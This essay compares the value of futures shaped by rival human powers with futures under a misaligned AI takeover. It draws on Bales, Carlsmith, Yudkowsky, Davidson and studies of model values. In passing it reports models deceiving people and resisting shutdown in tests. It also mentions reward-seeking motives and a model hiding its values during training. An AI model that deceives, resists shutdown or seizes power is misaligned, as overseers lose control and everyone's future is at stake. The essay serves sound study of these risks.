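# Futures controlled by rival states or factions compared with futures controlled by misaligned AI

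## The three futures and how to compare them

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build AI systems that can do most of the mental work people do, and eventually surpass them. If they succeed, whoever directs those systems may hold more power than any government has ever had, possibly enough to determine how civilization develops for a very long time. One worry is that the wrong people will control these systems. Another is that nobody will, because the systems will pursue their own aims. These worries favor different policies, since a country that hurries to beat a rival has less time to make its systems safe. It therefore matters how bad each outcome would be.

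"Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A "misaligned" AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, though it need not hate anyone. An "AI takeover" happens when a misaligned AI gains control of the world against human wishes.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales sets out the usual argument that this could happen. Some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and more of them usually helps more, so such a system has reason to gather a great deal. Future systems may be more capable than people in many fields, more numerous, and already at work inside armies and economies, so the attempt might succeed, at least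 if the systems can coordinate. And nobody has yet solved the technical problem of making sure their goals include any respect for human flourishing. Bales does not think the argument is decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

The stakes of the comparison come mostly from two ideas. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. "Lock-in" means that nobody can change the rulers or the ruling values any more, perhaps for as long as civilization lasts. If China won the AI race without a decisive strategic advantage, it would be richer and better armed, but other powers would remain. A tyranny without lock-in could still fall. It is far from clear whether superintelligence would deliver a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter under *China won't win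 the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a June 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the idea "tremendously underexamined" and accuses most people who invoke it of relying on intuition.

### Three outcomes on one scale

The comparison has three outcomes. The judge's own side, a rival human power, or a misaligned AI may end up shaping the long-run future. The rival can be a foreign government or a faction at home that the judge opposes.

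"Own side" depends on who is asking, and for much of the world neither superpower qualifies. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) wrote as a citizen of neither the US nor China. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China; USG is the US government; AGI is AI that matches people across most mental work.) He asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each power's AI, and whether anyone had written down a justification for preferring the American one.

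Bales keeps AI takeover apart from cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power for itself. The distinction is easy to lose. In an October 2025 LessWrong thread, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, one participant compared futures with and without "takeover", and another had to ask whether "no takeover" included worlds in which the CCP uses AI to take over. It did. ("X risk" is existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster.)

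The three futures can be compared on a scale where the future a person expects if their own side shapes it has a value of 1 and an empty or pointless universe has a value of 0. A rival-controlled future has value *r*, and a future under a misaligned AI has value *a*. These values represent preferences between gambles. For example, someone who sets *r* at 0.4 would be indifferent between a rival-controlled future for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of the own-side future and a 60% chance of the empty universe.

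The own-side future's value of 1 is an expected value, so it already includes the chance that one's own side handles the future badly. The best possible future could be worth far more than 1. A future full of suffering is worse than an empty universe, which is worth 0, so its value is negative. If that value is −0.5, a gamble between the suffering future and the own-side future is better than an empty universe only if the chance of the own-side future is greater than one in three. One participant in the October thread thought futures of vast suffering were "massively worse" than extinction, and suspected that fear of living under an all-powerful CCP influences even people who think that outcome is unlikely. The same participant did not expect an all-powerful American government to turn out well.

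On this scale, *r* can exceed 1 and *a* can exceed *r*. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, considers it plausible that a world seized by a person with AI would be worse than one seized by AI. A commenter on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be?*, a post that favours an American lead, said they were torn and perhaps slightly preferred the Chinese-dominated future, despite a family history with the CCP.

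### The yardstick changes the ranking

These disagreements are partly about facts and partly about what the scale measures, which people often haven't settled when they argue over whether China or a rogue AI would be worse.

One standard for comparing the futures is the welfare of people now alive, which depends on whether they survive and can live decent lives. Bales calls the loss of this "incapacitation", meaning that people can no longer get food and shelter, form social connections or build a meaningful life. A second standard is freedom and self-rule. The relevant loss here is what Bales calls "domination", or illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach, for example, has legitimate power over the team and does not disempower it, as long as the players consent and the coach serves their interests. A third standard is the scope-sensitive value of all reachable resources, meaning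 the matter and energy of every star system a spacefaring civilization could get to. On a scope-sensitive view, twice the resources, well used, are worth about twice as much.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the comparison can depend on the measure used. In the first, a misaligned superintelligence leaves humanity the Earth and the Sun, with plenty for everyone and no interference, and uses the rest of the universe for projects of no value. In the second, a rival party rules all of humanity permanently. It censors its subjects but gives them good food and medical care, and it fills the galaxies with moderately happy people.

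The two cases are about equal for the welfare of people now alive. On the scope-sensitive yardstick, the autocracy scores much higher, perhaps 0.3 or 0.5, while the AI's future scores almost nothing because one solar system is a tiny fraction of the resources that could have been used. People seem freer under the AI, which leaves them to run their own affairs. But Bales notes a tradition in political philosophy in which the ability to interfere counts as domination even if no one exercises it, and by that standard humanity would be unfree in both cases.

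Bales uses "disenfranchisement" only for humanity as a whole losing its influence over the shape of civilization. A world run on the whims of a single dictator would not count, because a human would still be deciding, though the dictator's subjects might reasonably not care about that distinction. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic control, and he mostly leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment would be.

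*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be?* is a useful example because it states its moral standard, a "fairly utilitarian perspective" on which rights and democracy matter for their effects on welfare. The post treats the persecution of minorities in this century as deeply tragic but small beside trillions of future lives, and it tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare under the CCP. It still ranks that future well below a liberal one, because it predicts that a CCP-run civilization would miss most of the value that further moral progress could bring. It also says that anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake should consider the CCP future considerably worse. A reader with different values could therefore accept all of the post's predictions and still choose a very different number for *r*.

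### Two claims in "it would be worse if China won"

The sentence "it would be worse if China won" combines two claims. The takeover-risk claim is that a Chinese lead makes an AI takeover more likely. The value claim is that the future would be worth less under Chinese control even if no AI takes over.

Famous statements of the case for an American lead tend to make the value claim. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a LessWrong post critical of such statements, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen on protecting "our way of life" from a "much darker Chinese vision", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on authoritarians who would use AI to cement their power. A commenter under the post makes the claim more carefully. If the great powers divide up space, the parts under the Chinese government might be illiberal in the ways China is now, and in a bad case a surveillance state would lock in something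 like its current ideology and cut off moral improvement. This version only requires that a stronger China bargains for a larger share, not that anyone has a decisive strategic advantage.

Jackson Wagner, replying to Tomás B., objected that people go straight to asking what a country's leaders would do with an obedient superintelligence. He argued that they should first ask whether the country's laboratories are likely to produce one.

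The October 2025 thread began with doubts about the takeover-risk claim. The original poster assumed that governments will at some point have to shut down or take over profitable AI projects for everyone's good, and did not see why the United States was the country to bet on for that. One participant answered that the badness of a Chinese win was "somewhat evenly split", with maybe 2/5 coming from a higher risk of misaligned AI takeover and 3/5 from a worse far future if no such takeover happens. The participant offered these fractions as guesses and added that worlds in which China wins are also worlds in which the race was close, which is dangerous whoever wins.

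Another participant doubted that most people who make either claim mean it. They suspected that these people hold the belief for some other reason and pick whichever justification is most likely to persuade the listener, having seen the same people name takeover risk as their main concern on one occasion and Chinese values on another. Someone else replied that this did not match their experience. Both accounts are anecdotal, but the two claims require different evidence and remedies, so it is hard to argue with someone who switches between them.

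Some arithmetic makes the relation between them clearer. Assume that whoever leads in AI shapes the future unless an AI takes over. Let *p* be the chance of an AI takeover if one's own side leads, and *q* the chance if the rival leads. An own-side lead is then worth (1 − *p*) + *pa*, and a rival lead is worth (1 − *q*)*r* + *qa*. The loss from a rival lead is the difference between the two, which one can rearrange as

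(*q* − *p*)(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

The left-hand product is the loss from extra takeover risk, and the right-hand product is the loss from a worse future without a takeover. With the invented values *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.4 and *a* = 0, the total loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and two fifths of it comes from takeover risk. If *r* rises to 0.9, so that the rival's future is nearly as good as one's own, the total loss falls to 0.25, and four fifths of it comes from takeover risk.

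However, the split between takeover risk and the worse future depends on how the loss is counted. The formula counts each extra AI takeover as the loss of an own-side future, worth 1. But if the rival is ahead, a takeover destroys the rival's future, worth only *r*. Counted that way, the same loss of 0.5 divides into 0.08 for takeover risk and 0.42 for the worse future. Both methods are correct and give the same total. The effects of the two claims therefore can't simply be added together. In the extreme case, someone who thinks CCP rule would be exactly as bad as an AI takeover (*r* = *a*) has no reason to mind that a Chinese lead makes a takeover more likely, since on that view a takeover would be no worse than the future it replaced.

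The takeover-risk claim could also be false. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* asks whether people who think a rogue superintelligence is far more likely than an obedient one should want China to lead, on the grounds that a party obsessed with keeping power would fear a machine it could not control. The post's answer, based on intuition, is a firm no. If *a* is 0, a Chinese lead is better only if China's chance of avoiding a takeover is more than 1/*r* times the American chance. At *r* = 0.4, China would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to avoid a takeover. At *r* = 0.9, it would have to be only about 11% more likely.

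### A lead of some months

The comparison so far assumes a choice between an American winner and a Chinese winner. Erich Grunewald pointed out in an April 2025 comment, which he linked again in the October thread, that people very rarely face that choice. He suggested a better model, though he still considered it flawed, in which the United States has AGI either way and China is either 6 to 12 months behind or 3 to 6 months behind. In this model, a policy such as restricting chip exports changes the length of the lead rather than moving the world from *r* to 1, and its value depends on what the leader does with the extra months.

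One participant in the thread favoured policies that widen the American lead, mostly because a larger lead would let the United States use some of it for safety without first needing an international agreement. This mattered somewhat more to the participant than whether China or the United States controlled an obedient superintelligence, though both mattered a lot and their order might well switch within six months. Others added that a wide lead might make American laboratories more willing to pause, and that a country well ahead would find it easier to propose an international halt without looking self-interested.

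The extra safety work might not help very much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, corrected a summary in the thread that had him saying it would be enough to spend 5% more than commercial self-interest dictates. He had meant enough for a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and the chance of a takeover would still be perhaps 50%.

The leader in an AI race may not use its lead to improve safety at all. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay addressed to people who want to race, supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China and asks them what happens next. If the United States stands by while China catches up, the race has gained only a delay before China has AGI too.

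## Whether people's values are closer to each other than to an AI's

How much a country should give up for a longer lead depends on *r*, the value of a rival-controlled future, and *a*, the value of a future under a misaligned AI. One reason to put *r* far above *a* is that a foreign victor is still human. Chinese officials fall in love, enjoy music and worry about their children, as American officials do. If they shaped the long-run future, they would presumably fill it with at least some love, play, beauty and friendship, and people elsewhere could recognize that future as worth having. An AI produced by a training process nobody fully understands might not care about any of these things.

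Davidson makes a similar point, though he leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, so a guess about a randomly chosen person's values is unlikely to be wildly wrong. He thinks future AI systems might turn out nicer than people on average, but that the range of possibilities is much wider.

The argument needs three premises. People must share a core of values. They must still share it on reflection (after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions). And the shared core must survive powerful optimization, in which someone uses a superintelligence to rearrange whole star systems to suit their values as well as possible. Two people who agree about almost everything today might want to arrange a galaxy in very different ways.

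That people share a core of values is the easiest premise to check. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, collected between 2017 and 2022, as a baseline for judging AI models. The researchers converted the answers into scores on ten values from a standard psychological theory, such as power, tradition and self-direction. The scores formed one broad, densely connected cloud. The researchers divided it into five types of people, including a "Curious Idealist" (37% of respondents) and a "Conventional Authority" type (14%), and found that countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they have. The method partly guarantees this, because sorting everyone into five types makes every country some mixture of the five. The result is still some evidence that a foreign population consists of familiar sorts of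 people, though its rulers are not a random sample of that population.

### The claim that value is fragile

The premise about optimization conflicts with an old argument in AI safety. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail. That future could still look unfamiliar, and he would be happy with strange beings pursuing pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thought valuable things appear only where something that values them acts to create them, so a wonderful alien civilization won't come about by accident.

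Yudkowsky gives examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that places no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, but Yudkowsky was unsure whether this last case is possible. In each example, one missing value ruins the whole future, though he did not claim that every omission would.

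Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would find endless repetition pointless only if it already disliked repetition. An efficient agent explores until it finds a good enough option, then keeps choosing it. In his view, the human desire for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how evolution built people.

Yudkowsky's list of essentials may be fairly short. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value, and adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those few. Yudkowsky also called making such a list a fool's errand, so relying on it heavily would be a mistake. But if it is roughly right, only a very unusual human rival would lack anything on it.

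The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also sets out a more general argument for fragility in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Two sets of values can agree well about the options people ordinarily face, because those options are limited. A powerful optimizer searches far more options and picks whichever scores highest by its own values. If the two sets of values stop agreeing across that wider range, the highest score by one is no evidence of a good score by the other. Someone with the other values should then expect about as much value from the result as from a random arrangement of matter, which is almost none. This problem is known as "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

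Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive. Someone would need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The researcher Katja Grace has also pointed out that Yudkowsky's missing ingredients are quite specific ways for values to differ slightly.

### Other people as paperclip makers

The fragility argument also leads to a broader conclusion than its users usually want because, as Carlsmith points out, it applies to anyone's values. If slightly wrong values plus extreme optimization give a worthless future, a human with slightly different values and total power is a "paperclipper" too. In this literature, a paperclipper is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips and, by extension, any agent whose ideal future would be worthless to the person judging it.

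Some of his own friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of pleasant illusions inside a machine, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of value shattering. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs, but if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also disagree over the exact definition of pleasure. And many people's values are partly selfish. If Bob wants pleasure for Bob and Sally wants pleasure for Sally, their goals can conflict even though their psychology is similar.

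Carlsmith draws on the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that moral systems agree on giving to charity and not stealing from the poor because people built them to fit familiar cases like these. Their differences become apparent only in unfamiliar cases, so Alexander compares the systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then branch off to opposite ends of the region.

Someone who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would not trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, since reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith disagrees and thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who uses fragility to argue that AI is dangerous needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to humans.

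The view that value is extremely fragile also gives Americans little reason to fear a future controlled by China more than one controlled by their own country. If any small difference in values is ruinous, an American should expect almost nothing good from American leaders either, since those leaders don't share that person's exact values. To worry seriously about Chinese leaders' values but not American leaders', that person would have to think value is moderately fragile, so that the differences between the two countries' leaders matter a great deal and the differences among Americans matter much less.

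### What might hold people together

The usual reply is that people's values would converge with reflection. Someone who feels no compassion might choose to take a pill that restored it if they were fully informed. Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky might agree about experience machines after a few more centuries of argument. If everyone would hold the same values after reflection, even extreme optimization by one person would be fine for the rest.

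Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doubts it because of how the same writers describe AI. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal. A mind that resolves its internal conflicts could therefore settle on any of a vast number of consistent goals. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, expects early AI minds to be messy, with final goals that depend on small details of how they sort themselves out, which Carlsmith notes is also a fair description of people.

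It is hard to identify anything that would make people's values converge but not those of AI systems. If there are moral facts that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover and care about, they should influence a superintelligence at least as much as a state's leaders. If convergence depends on human psychology instead, it may not extend to AI, but people's psychology also varies, so the question becomes how much similarity is enough. People have similarities in their bodies, genes and upbringings that no AI shares, so their values would probably end up closer to each other's than to an AI's, but this is far from showing that people would end up with the same values.

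In another reply, a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that if adding powerful beings with different values made a person worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. He doubts that anyone would be better off, selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He thinks adding tens of billions of human-level AI agents wouldn't make people worse off either, provided the agents aren't warlike and don't form a coalition against people.

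Steven Byrnes, who studies hypothetical AI designs modelled on the brain, objected that human society is a special case. People's everyday interests overlap (hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air), and most people care about others for their own sake. The few who treat everyone else only as means already do a lot of damage, and it would be a disaster if nine out of ten people were like that. Barnett answered that the world runs mostly on selfishness anyway. As Adam Smith observed, the baker sells bread for his own benefit. Even thoroughly selfish people have good reason to obey the law and keep their promises, because others will stop dealing with them if they don't.

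Barnett may be right about societies in which nobody can overpower everyone else. But a victor with a decisive strategic advantage doesn't need to trade with others, and no one can punish it for breaking promises. Self-interested trade therefore does little for *r* or *a* in the futures that people fear most. Concern for others could still help there, if it survives absolute power, because part of what the victor wants would then depend on what other people want. Carlsmith made a related observation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that people live comfortably with large differences in values and start to worry about them when somebody might seize enormous power over everyone else.

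### Underweighting an ingredient and leaving it out

A small model helps show which differences in values are dangerous. Suppose Maya cares about play and friendship and has one unit of resources to divide between them. If she gives *x* to play and *y* to friendship, so that *x* + *y* = 1, she values the result at √(*xy*). Her best option is an equal split, which is worth 0.5 to her. Because the formula multiplies *x* and *y*, the result is worth nothing to her if either is zero.

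A victor who cares only about play sets *x* = 1 and leaves Maya with 0. A victor who cares about both play and friendship, but much more about play, might maximize *x*^0.9 · *y*^0.1. The maximum divides the resources in proportion to the exponents, so this victor sets *x* = 0.9, and Maya gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, or 60% of her best. She gets this much even though she has no influence over the outcome and the victor gives play nine times as much weight as friendship, which is badly wrong by her standards.

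More generally, if a victor puts weight *w* on play and 1 − *w* on friendship, Maya gets a fraction 2√(*w*(1 − *w*)) of the value of her best possible future.

| Victor's weight on play | Maya's share of her best |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% |

The loss is small across a wide range of weights on friendship and becomes severe only when that weight is close to zero. If there are ten equally important ingredients that combine in the same way, Maya gets about 87% of the value of her best outcome when the victor gives one ingredient a tenth of its proper weight, but she gets nothing when the victor leaves that ingredient out, even if the other nine are exactly right.

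An omission is fatal in this example because Maya's value function multiplies the two goods. If she valued √*x* + √*y* instead, she would get about 71% of her best from a victor who cared only about play. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that one agrees that, say, a universe without conscious beings is worthless whatever else it contains. Someone who thinks good things mostly add up should worry less about losing one of them.

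Value can also collapse when the victor's weights are perfect, as in this small example of extremal Goodhart. Suppose someone invents a counterfeit of friendship that gives people the feeling of having friends without any actual friends, and takes half the resources to produce. Maya wants only real friendship. A victor who weighs play and friendship exactly as she does, but is indifferent between real and counterfeit friendship, will spend half the resources on play and half on counterfeits. Her formula gives this outcome a value of 0. Before the invention, the two of them would have made identical choices, so nobody could have learned by observing them that they wanted different things.

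### Human rivals

Most political conflict looks like a disagreement about how much weight to give shared values. A government that values order and national strength far more than personal freedom, but still values freedom somewhat, resembles the victor who sets *x* = 0.9. A party that cares about its own people's families and music probably values love and beauty. If most rivals are like this, *r* could be well above zero even under one whose priorities the judge finds appalling.

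Some human values do leave out something that other people consider essential, or accept a counterfeit of it. A victor who was content with experience machines would ruin the future for somebody who insists on contact with reality, and a strict egoist might see no use for other people. How much this matters depends partly on whether people act on their theories. A philosopher who endorses filling the galaxies with identical moments of bliss might find the idea repellent once they had the power to do it, and change the theory. But people mostly learn their morals among equals who can hurt them, and someone whose power leaves them without equals may reason their way to values that their earlier self would have hated.

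The following numbers are invented to illustrate how these possibilities affect the comparison. Suppose the own-side future is Maya's best, with a value of 1. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that a human rival merely underweights something she cares about, leaving 0.6, and a 20% chance that it omits something essential or replaces it with something that only resembles it, leaving 0. Then *r* is 0.48. If the corresponding chances for a misaligned AI are 30% and 70%, *a* is 0.18. If they were also 80% and 20%, *a* would equal *r*. So the argument that a foreign victor is still human depends heavily on how likely an AI's aims are to omit or replace something essential in this way.

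### What AI models seem to value

Davidson doubts that AI systems will care about alien things. He argues that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts, which both people and AI systems learn. Developers will also try hard to make AI systems want things that are good by human standards, so he expects that even an AI that seized power would pursue goals that people recognize and would broadly approve of. He allows that a great change in how an AI understands the world could upset this, as scientific progress upset the belief that God was the only good, but he thinks human values could shift in the same way.

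Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) gives some support to the first part of this. Developers first train models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models acquire concepts such as honesty very early. By contrast, natural selection could not aim human desires directly at spreading one's genes, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. Still, an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. It can also have goals built around a human concept and share no human values. Carlsmith remarks that an AI that maximized paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would be "human-like" in his sense.

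Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what models value by putting 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and comparing the answers with human survey data. By their measure, most models were further from their closest country than the two most different national groups were from each other (a distance of 0.484). The models clustered tightly at what the researchers describe as an idealized edge of human values. About half of a representative set of 21 models varied less in their answers than the least varied national group did.

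This is limited evidence that AI systems are more foreign to any country than any country is to another, because the scores cover only ten human values, so a model can differ from people only in how much weight it gives to each. The method could not detect a desire for paperclips, or a concept of benevolence that goes wrong in unfamiliar circumstances. Comparing countries also understates how much people differ, because individuals within a country usually differ from each other much more than country averages do. The results are consistent with models having unusual weights on familiar values, which would be survivable by the arithmetic above, but they can't rule out anything worse.

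*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reached a more reassuring result with a different method. Ten leading models chose what to do in 3,000 realistic dilemmas, and every pair of models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or higher. The 47 human participants varied a great deal, but their average choices closely matched those of the models. The two studies disagree on details such as stimulation, one of the ten values. *Knowing But Not Doing* found that most models give it little weight, while Zhang and colleagues placed the large commercial models nearest to a human type that scores very high on it. A model's apparent values evidently depend a good deal on how researchers measure them.

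Its other finding is that the values models reported on a standard test only weakly predicted their choices in the dilemmas, with an average correlation of 0.32. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. This is a reason for caution about all such questionnaires. The dilemmas were also only written questions, with nothing at stake for the model.

Carlsmith told Patel that what a model says is weak evidence of the criteria it would use to choose between plans, because developers adjust the model until it says what they want to hear. Patel replied that children whose parents punish them for defying their culture's values usually grow up to hold those values. Carlsmith agreed that AI training might work like this, but he worried about a system that, while still in training, already has very different values and understands its situation, because it could hide what it wants.

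Models' misbehavior is more informative. By late 2025, there were many cases of models deceiving people or resisting shutdown in tests. Carlsmith observed that they mostly did so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing the task, being helpful or staying in operation. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue to pursue a strange goal, though he thought this could change quickly. He still thinks it quite plausible that the underlying motives are alien, and he found some of the private reasoning that models produced in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research rather creepy.

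Yudkowsky no longer emphasizes the near miss. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but forgets music. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in the situations it trained on, but whose ideal outcome elsewhere is nothing like what its developers hoped for. In Maya's terms, this is the counterfeit case, and today's evidence is least useful here because the victor and Maya behave identically until the counterfeit becomes available.

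Carlsmith himself hopes that an AI needn't have perfect goals if it reliably refuses to seize power. He makes a comparison with images: a slightly odd concept of a cat is good enough for recognizing a picture of one, but may not be for producing the most cat-like image possible. This is a reason to think a takeover is less likely, but it does little to raise *a*, which matters only if the AI does seize power.

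Future training may also produce motives less human than those today's models show. Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, reasons that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably are too. But nobody knows what code would give them the necessary concern for others. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* names reward-seeking as a leading candidate for an unintended motive. For example, an AI might want a grader to score its behavior highly. If such an AI wanted ever more of this and controlled the universe's resources, its plans would not include friendship or beauty.

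Davidson raises the same concern about his own optimism. As developers run out of internet text, he expects a growing share of training to consist of games, programming and research tasks that a computer grades automatically. This could give an AI a strong desire to solve hard problems, or an aversion to a clock that shows the task running late, and the AI might then use the future for something almost worthless to people. He guesses that if developers also gave such systems some training in kindness and honesty, the systems would have a mixture of goals, and would waste large parts of the future while creating a lot of value in the rest. To improve the odds, he suggests that developers could train a programming model inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grade it on how well it treats them.

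## How much a victor's tolerance preserves

A victor can leave people alone without sharing their aims. Most people in a free country have neighbors whose religion or politics they dislike, but they can live with this because the neighbors let them run their own lives. Someone might accept foreign rule for the same reason. If the Chinese government came to dominate the world but let Australians keep their homes, elect their own parliament and teach their children what they liked, an Australian who had hoped for a different winner would still have most of what they wanted to protect.

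"Tolerance" here means leaving others their lives, property and self-rule when one could take them. It differs from agreement, since one must oppose what one tolerates, as Cohen points out in *Toleration* (2013). It also requires less than kindness, because a tolerant victor might do nothing for a starving neighbor. A government that spares its neighbor only because the neighbor has nuclear weapons is deterred rather than tolerant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Toleration* likewise counts only voluntary restraint, and says that people who put up with what they can't stop are merely enduring it. But it allows that a weak group can be tolerant if it wouldn't suppress others once it had the power. Tolerance therefore depends on what someone would do with power they may not have yet, which makes it hard to observe in advance.

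### Law-abiding lovers of paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that discussions of AI risk often conflate two worries. One is that AI systems will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AI systems will gain enough power to steer civilization by their own values, making the future worth almost nothing.

Even an agent with attractive goals could kill everyone. In theory, a utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible and has enough power should take human bodies apart, because the same atoms could produce more pleasure in another form. This utilitarian lacks what Carlsmith calls niceness, which gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. Carlsmith borrows an example from a conversation between Yudkowsky and the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Fridman imagines that very slow aliens, whose society he dislikes,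 have trapped him in a computer. Fridman could slaughter them all as he escapes, but he eventually agrees that he wouldn't.

Carlsmith's account of boundaries is closer to tolerance than his account of niceness, which also includes respect and help that requires little of the helper. People divide the world into spheres, such as a body, a house or a country, and treat each one as somebody's own business. A "meddling preference" is a preference about what others do inside their own sphere. Most theories of what makes a world good contain such preferences, because they apply to the whole world, including other people's spheres.

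Carlsmith then imagines a liberal society in which an extra cultural group appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they most want to spend their own money on making paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, this is no more of a problem than stamp collecting or Mormonism. But the group is also smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. It grows rich through honest trade that benefits everybody, and within a few decades it will have more power than all other groups combined. He stipulates that its members will follow the same norms even then. They kill nobody, and other people keep private domains that are very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

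Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of loss from a massacre, and one that justifies different responses. People may use violence against someone who breaks into their house to kill them. A rival who respects everyone's basic rights but wants the empty galaxies for something else is more like a country racing to settle uninhabited land. Competing with such a rival is fine, but anyone who attacks it becomes the aggressor. If Carlsmith is right, a rival state's tolerance affects both how bad losing would be and how far a country may go to prevent it. Dislike of what China would do with distant galaxies might justify building AI faster, but it would hardly justify a war.

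### Four victors

A victor can be tolerant or intolerant, and its aims can resemble other people's or be alien to them.

| Victor | People now alive | Their communities | Unclaimed resources of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant, similar aims | Keep their lives and property | Govern themselves | Mostly serve purposes other people would recognize as good |
| Tolerant, alien aims | Keep their lives and property | Govern themselves within what they already hold | Serve purposes worthless to everyone else |
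| Intolerant, similar aims | Live if they conform or are useful | Have to assimilate or disband | Support a good deal of love, play and beauty, in the victor's version |
| Intolerant, alien aims | Probably die | Disappear with their members | Serve purposes worthless to everyone else |

People who lose to the first victor lose mainly influence, and many citizens of small countries already live with little of it. The second victor is the paperclip group. The fourth is the AI in the usual takeover story, which has no interest in people and could use the matter they are made of.

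The danger of the third victor is easy to underrate because its aims sound pleasant. A government might value music, family life and scientific discovery and still close every school that teaches in a minority language. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* considers it possible that a dominant China would assimilate minorities such as the Tibetans and Uyghurs, brutally if necessary, or simply leave them underrepresented among space colonists and digital minds (minds that exist as software). At the extreme, an intolerant victor would kill the people in its way and fill the galaxies with other people who are happy.

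Intolerance can also prevent good uses of empty space. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may have "fussy" preferences, which condemn almost every possible arrangement of matter, including ones full of flourishing people. A fanatic who loves families, as most people do, but regards every family outside the faith as an abomination might leave a galaxy empty rather than let nonbelievers live there.

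Whether a tolerant victor with alien aims is better than an intolerant one with similar aims depends on how we measure value. On a scope-sensitive view, it depends on how much of space the tolerant victor leaves to others. Suppose the intolerant victor's use of space is worth 0.6, as it was to Maya when the victor gave play nine times the weight of friendship. The victor with alien aims would then have to leave other people 60% of all reachable resources to match it. Respecting what people already own would leave them far less, since nobody owns anything outside the solar system.

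The argument from tolerance is seriously limited because tolerance protects only people who exist and things that already belong to someone. The trillions of people who might have lived around other stars have no property to respect, and if they never exist, nobody has wronged them in the way that a thief or a murderer wrongs a victim. Carlsmith accepts that a society could keep to minimal liberal norms, including respect for property and democratic lawmaking, while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. His remedy is for somebody who cares about these things to have enough power to keep them going. So a scope-sensitive person who takes comfort in a rival's tolerance should ask how much of space their own side would already hold when the rival won.

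### Cruelty inside tolerated enclaves

Self-rule also protects people who want to do terrible things with it. Wei Dai, who perhaps slightly preferred a Chinese-dominated future, feared this in a Western one. In a comment on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, he wrote that Western subcultures might break off into self-sufficient communities or space colonies, with vast computing power and their own rules. Such a colony could create enormous numbers of digital minds and treat them however it liked. The usual protection for people born into a harsh community is a right to leave, which wouldn't help a mind built to be tortured.

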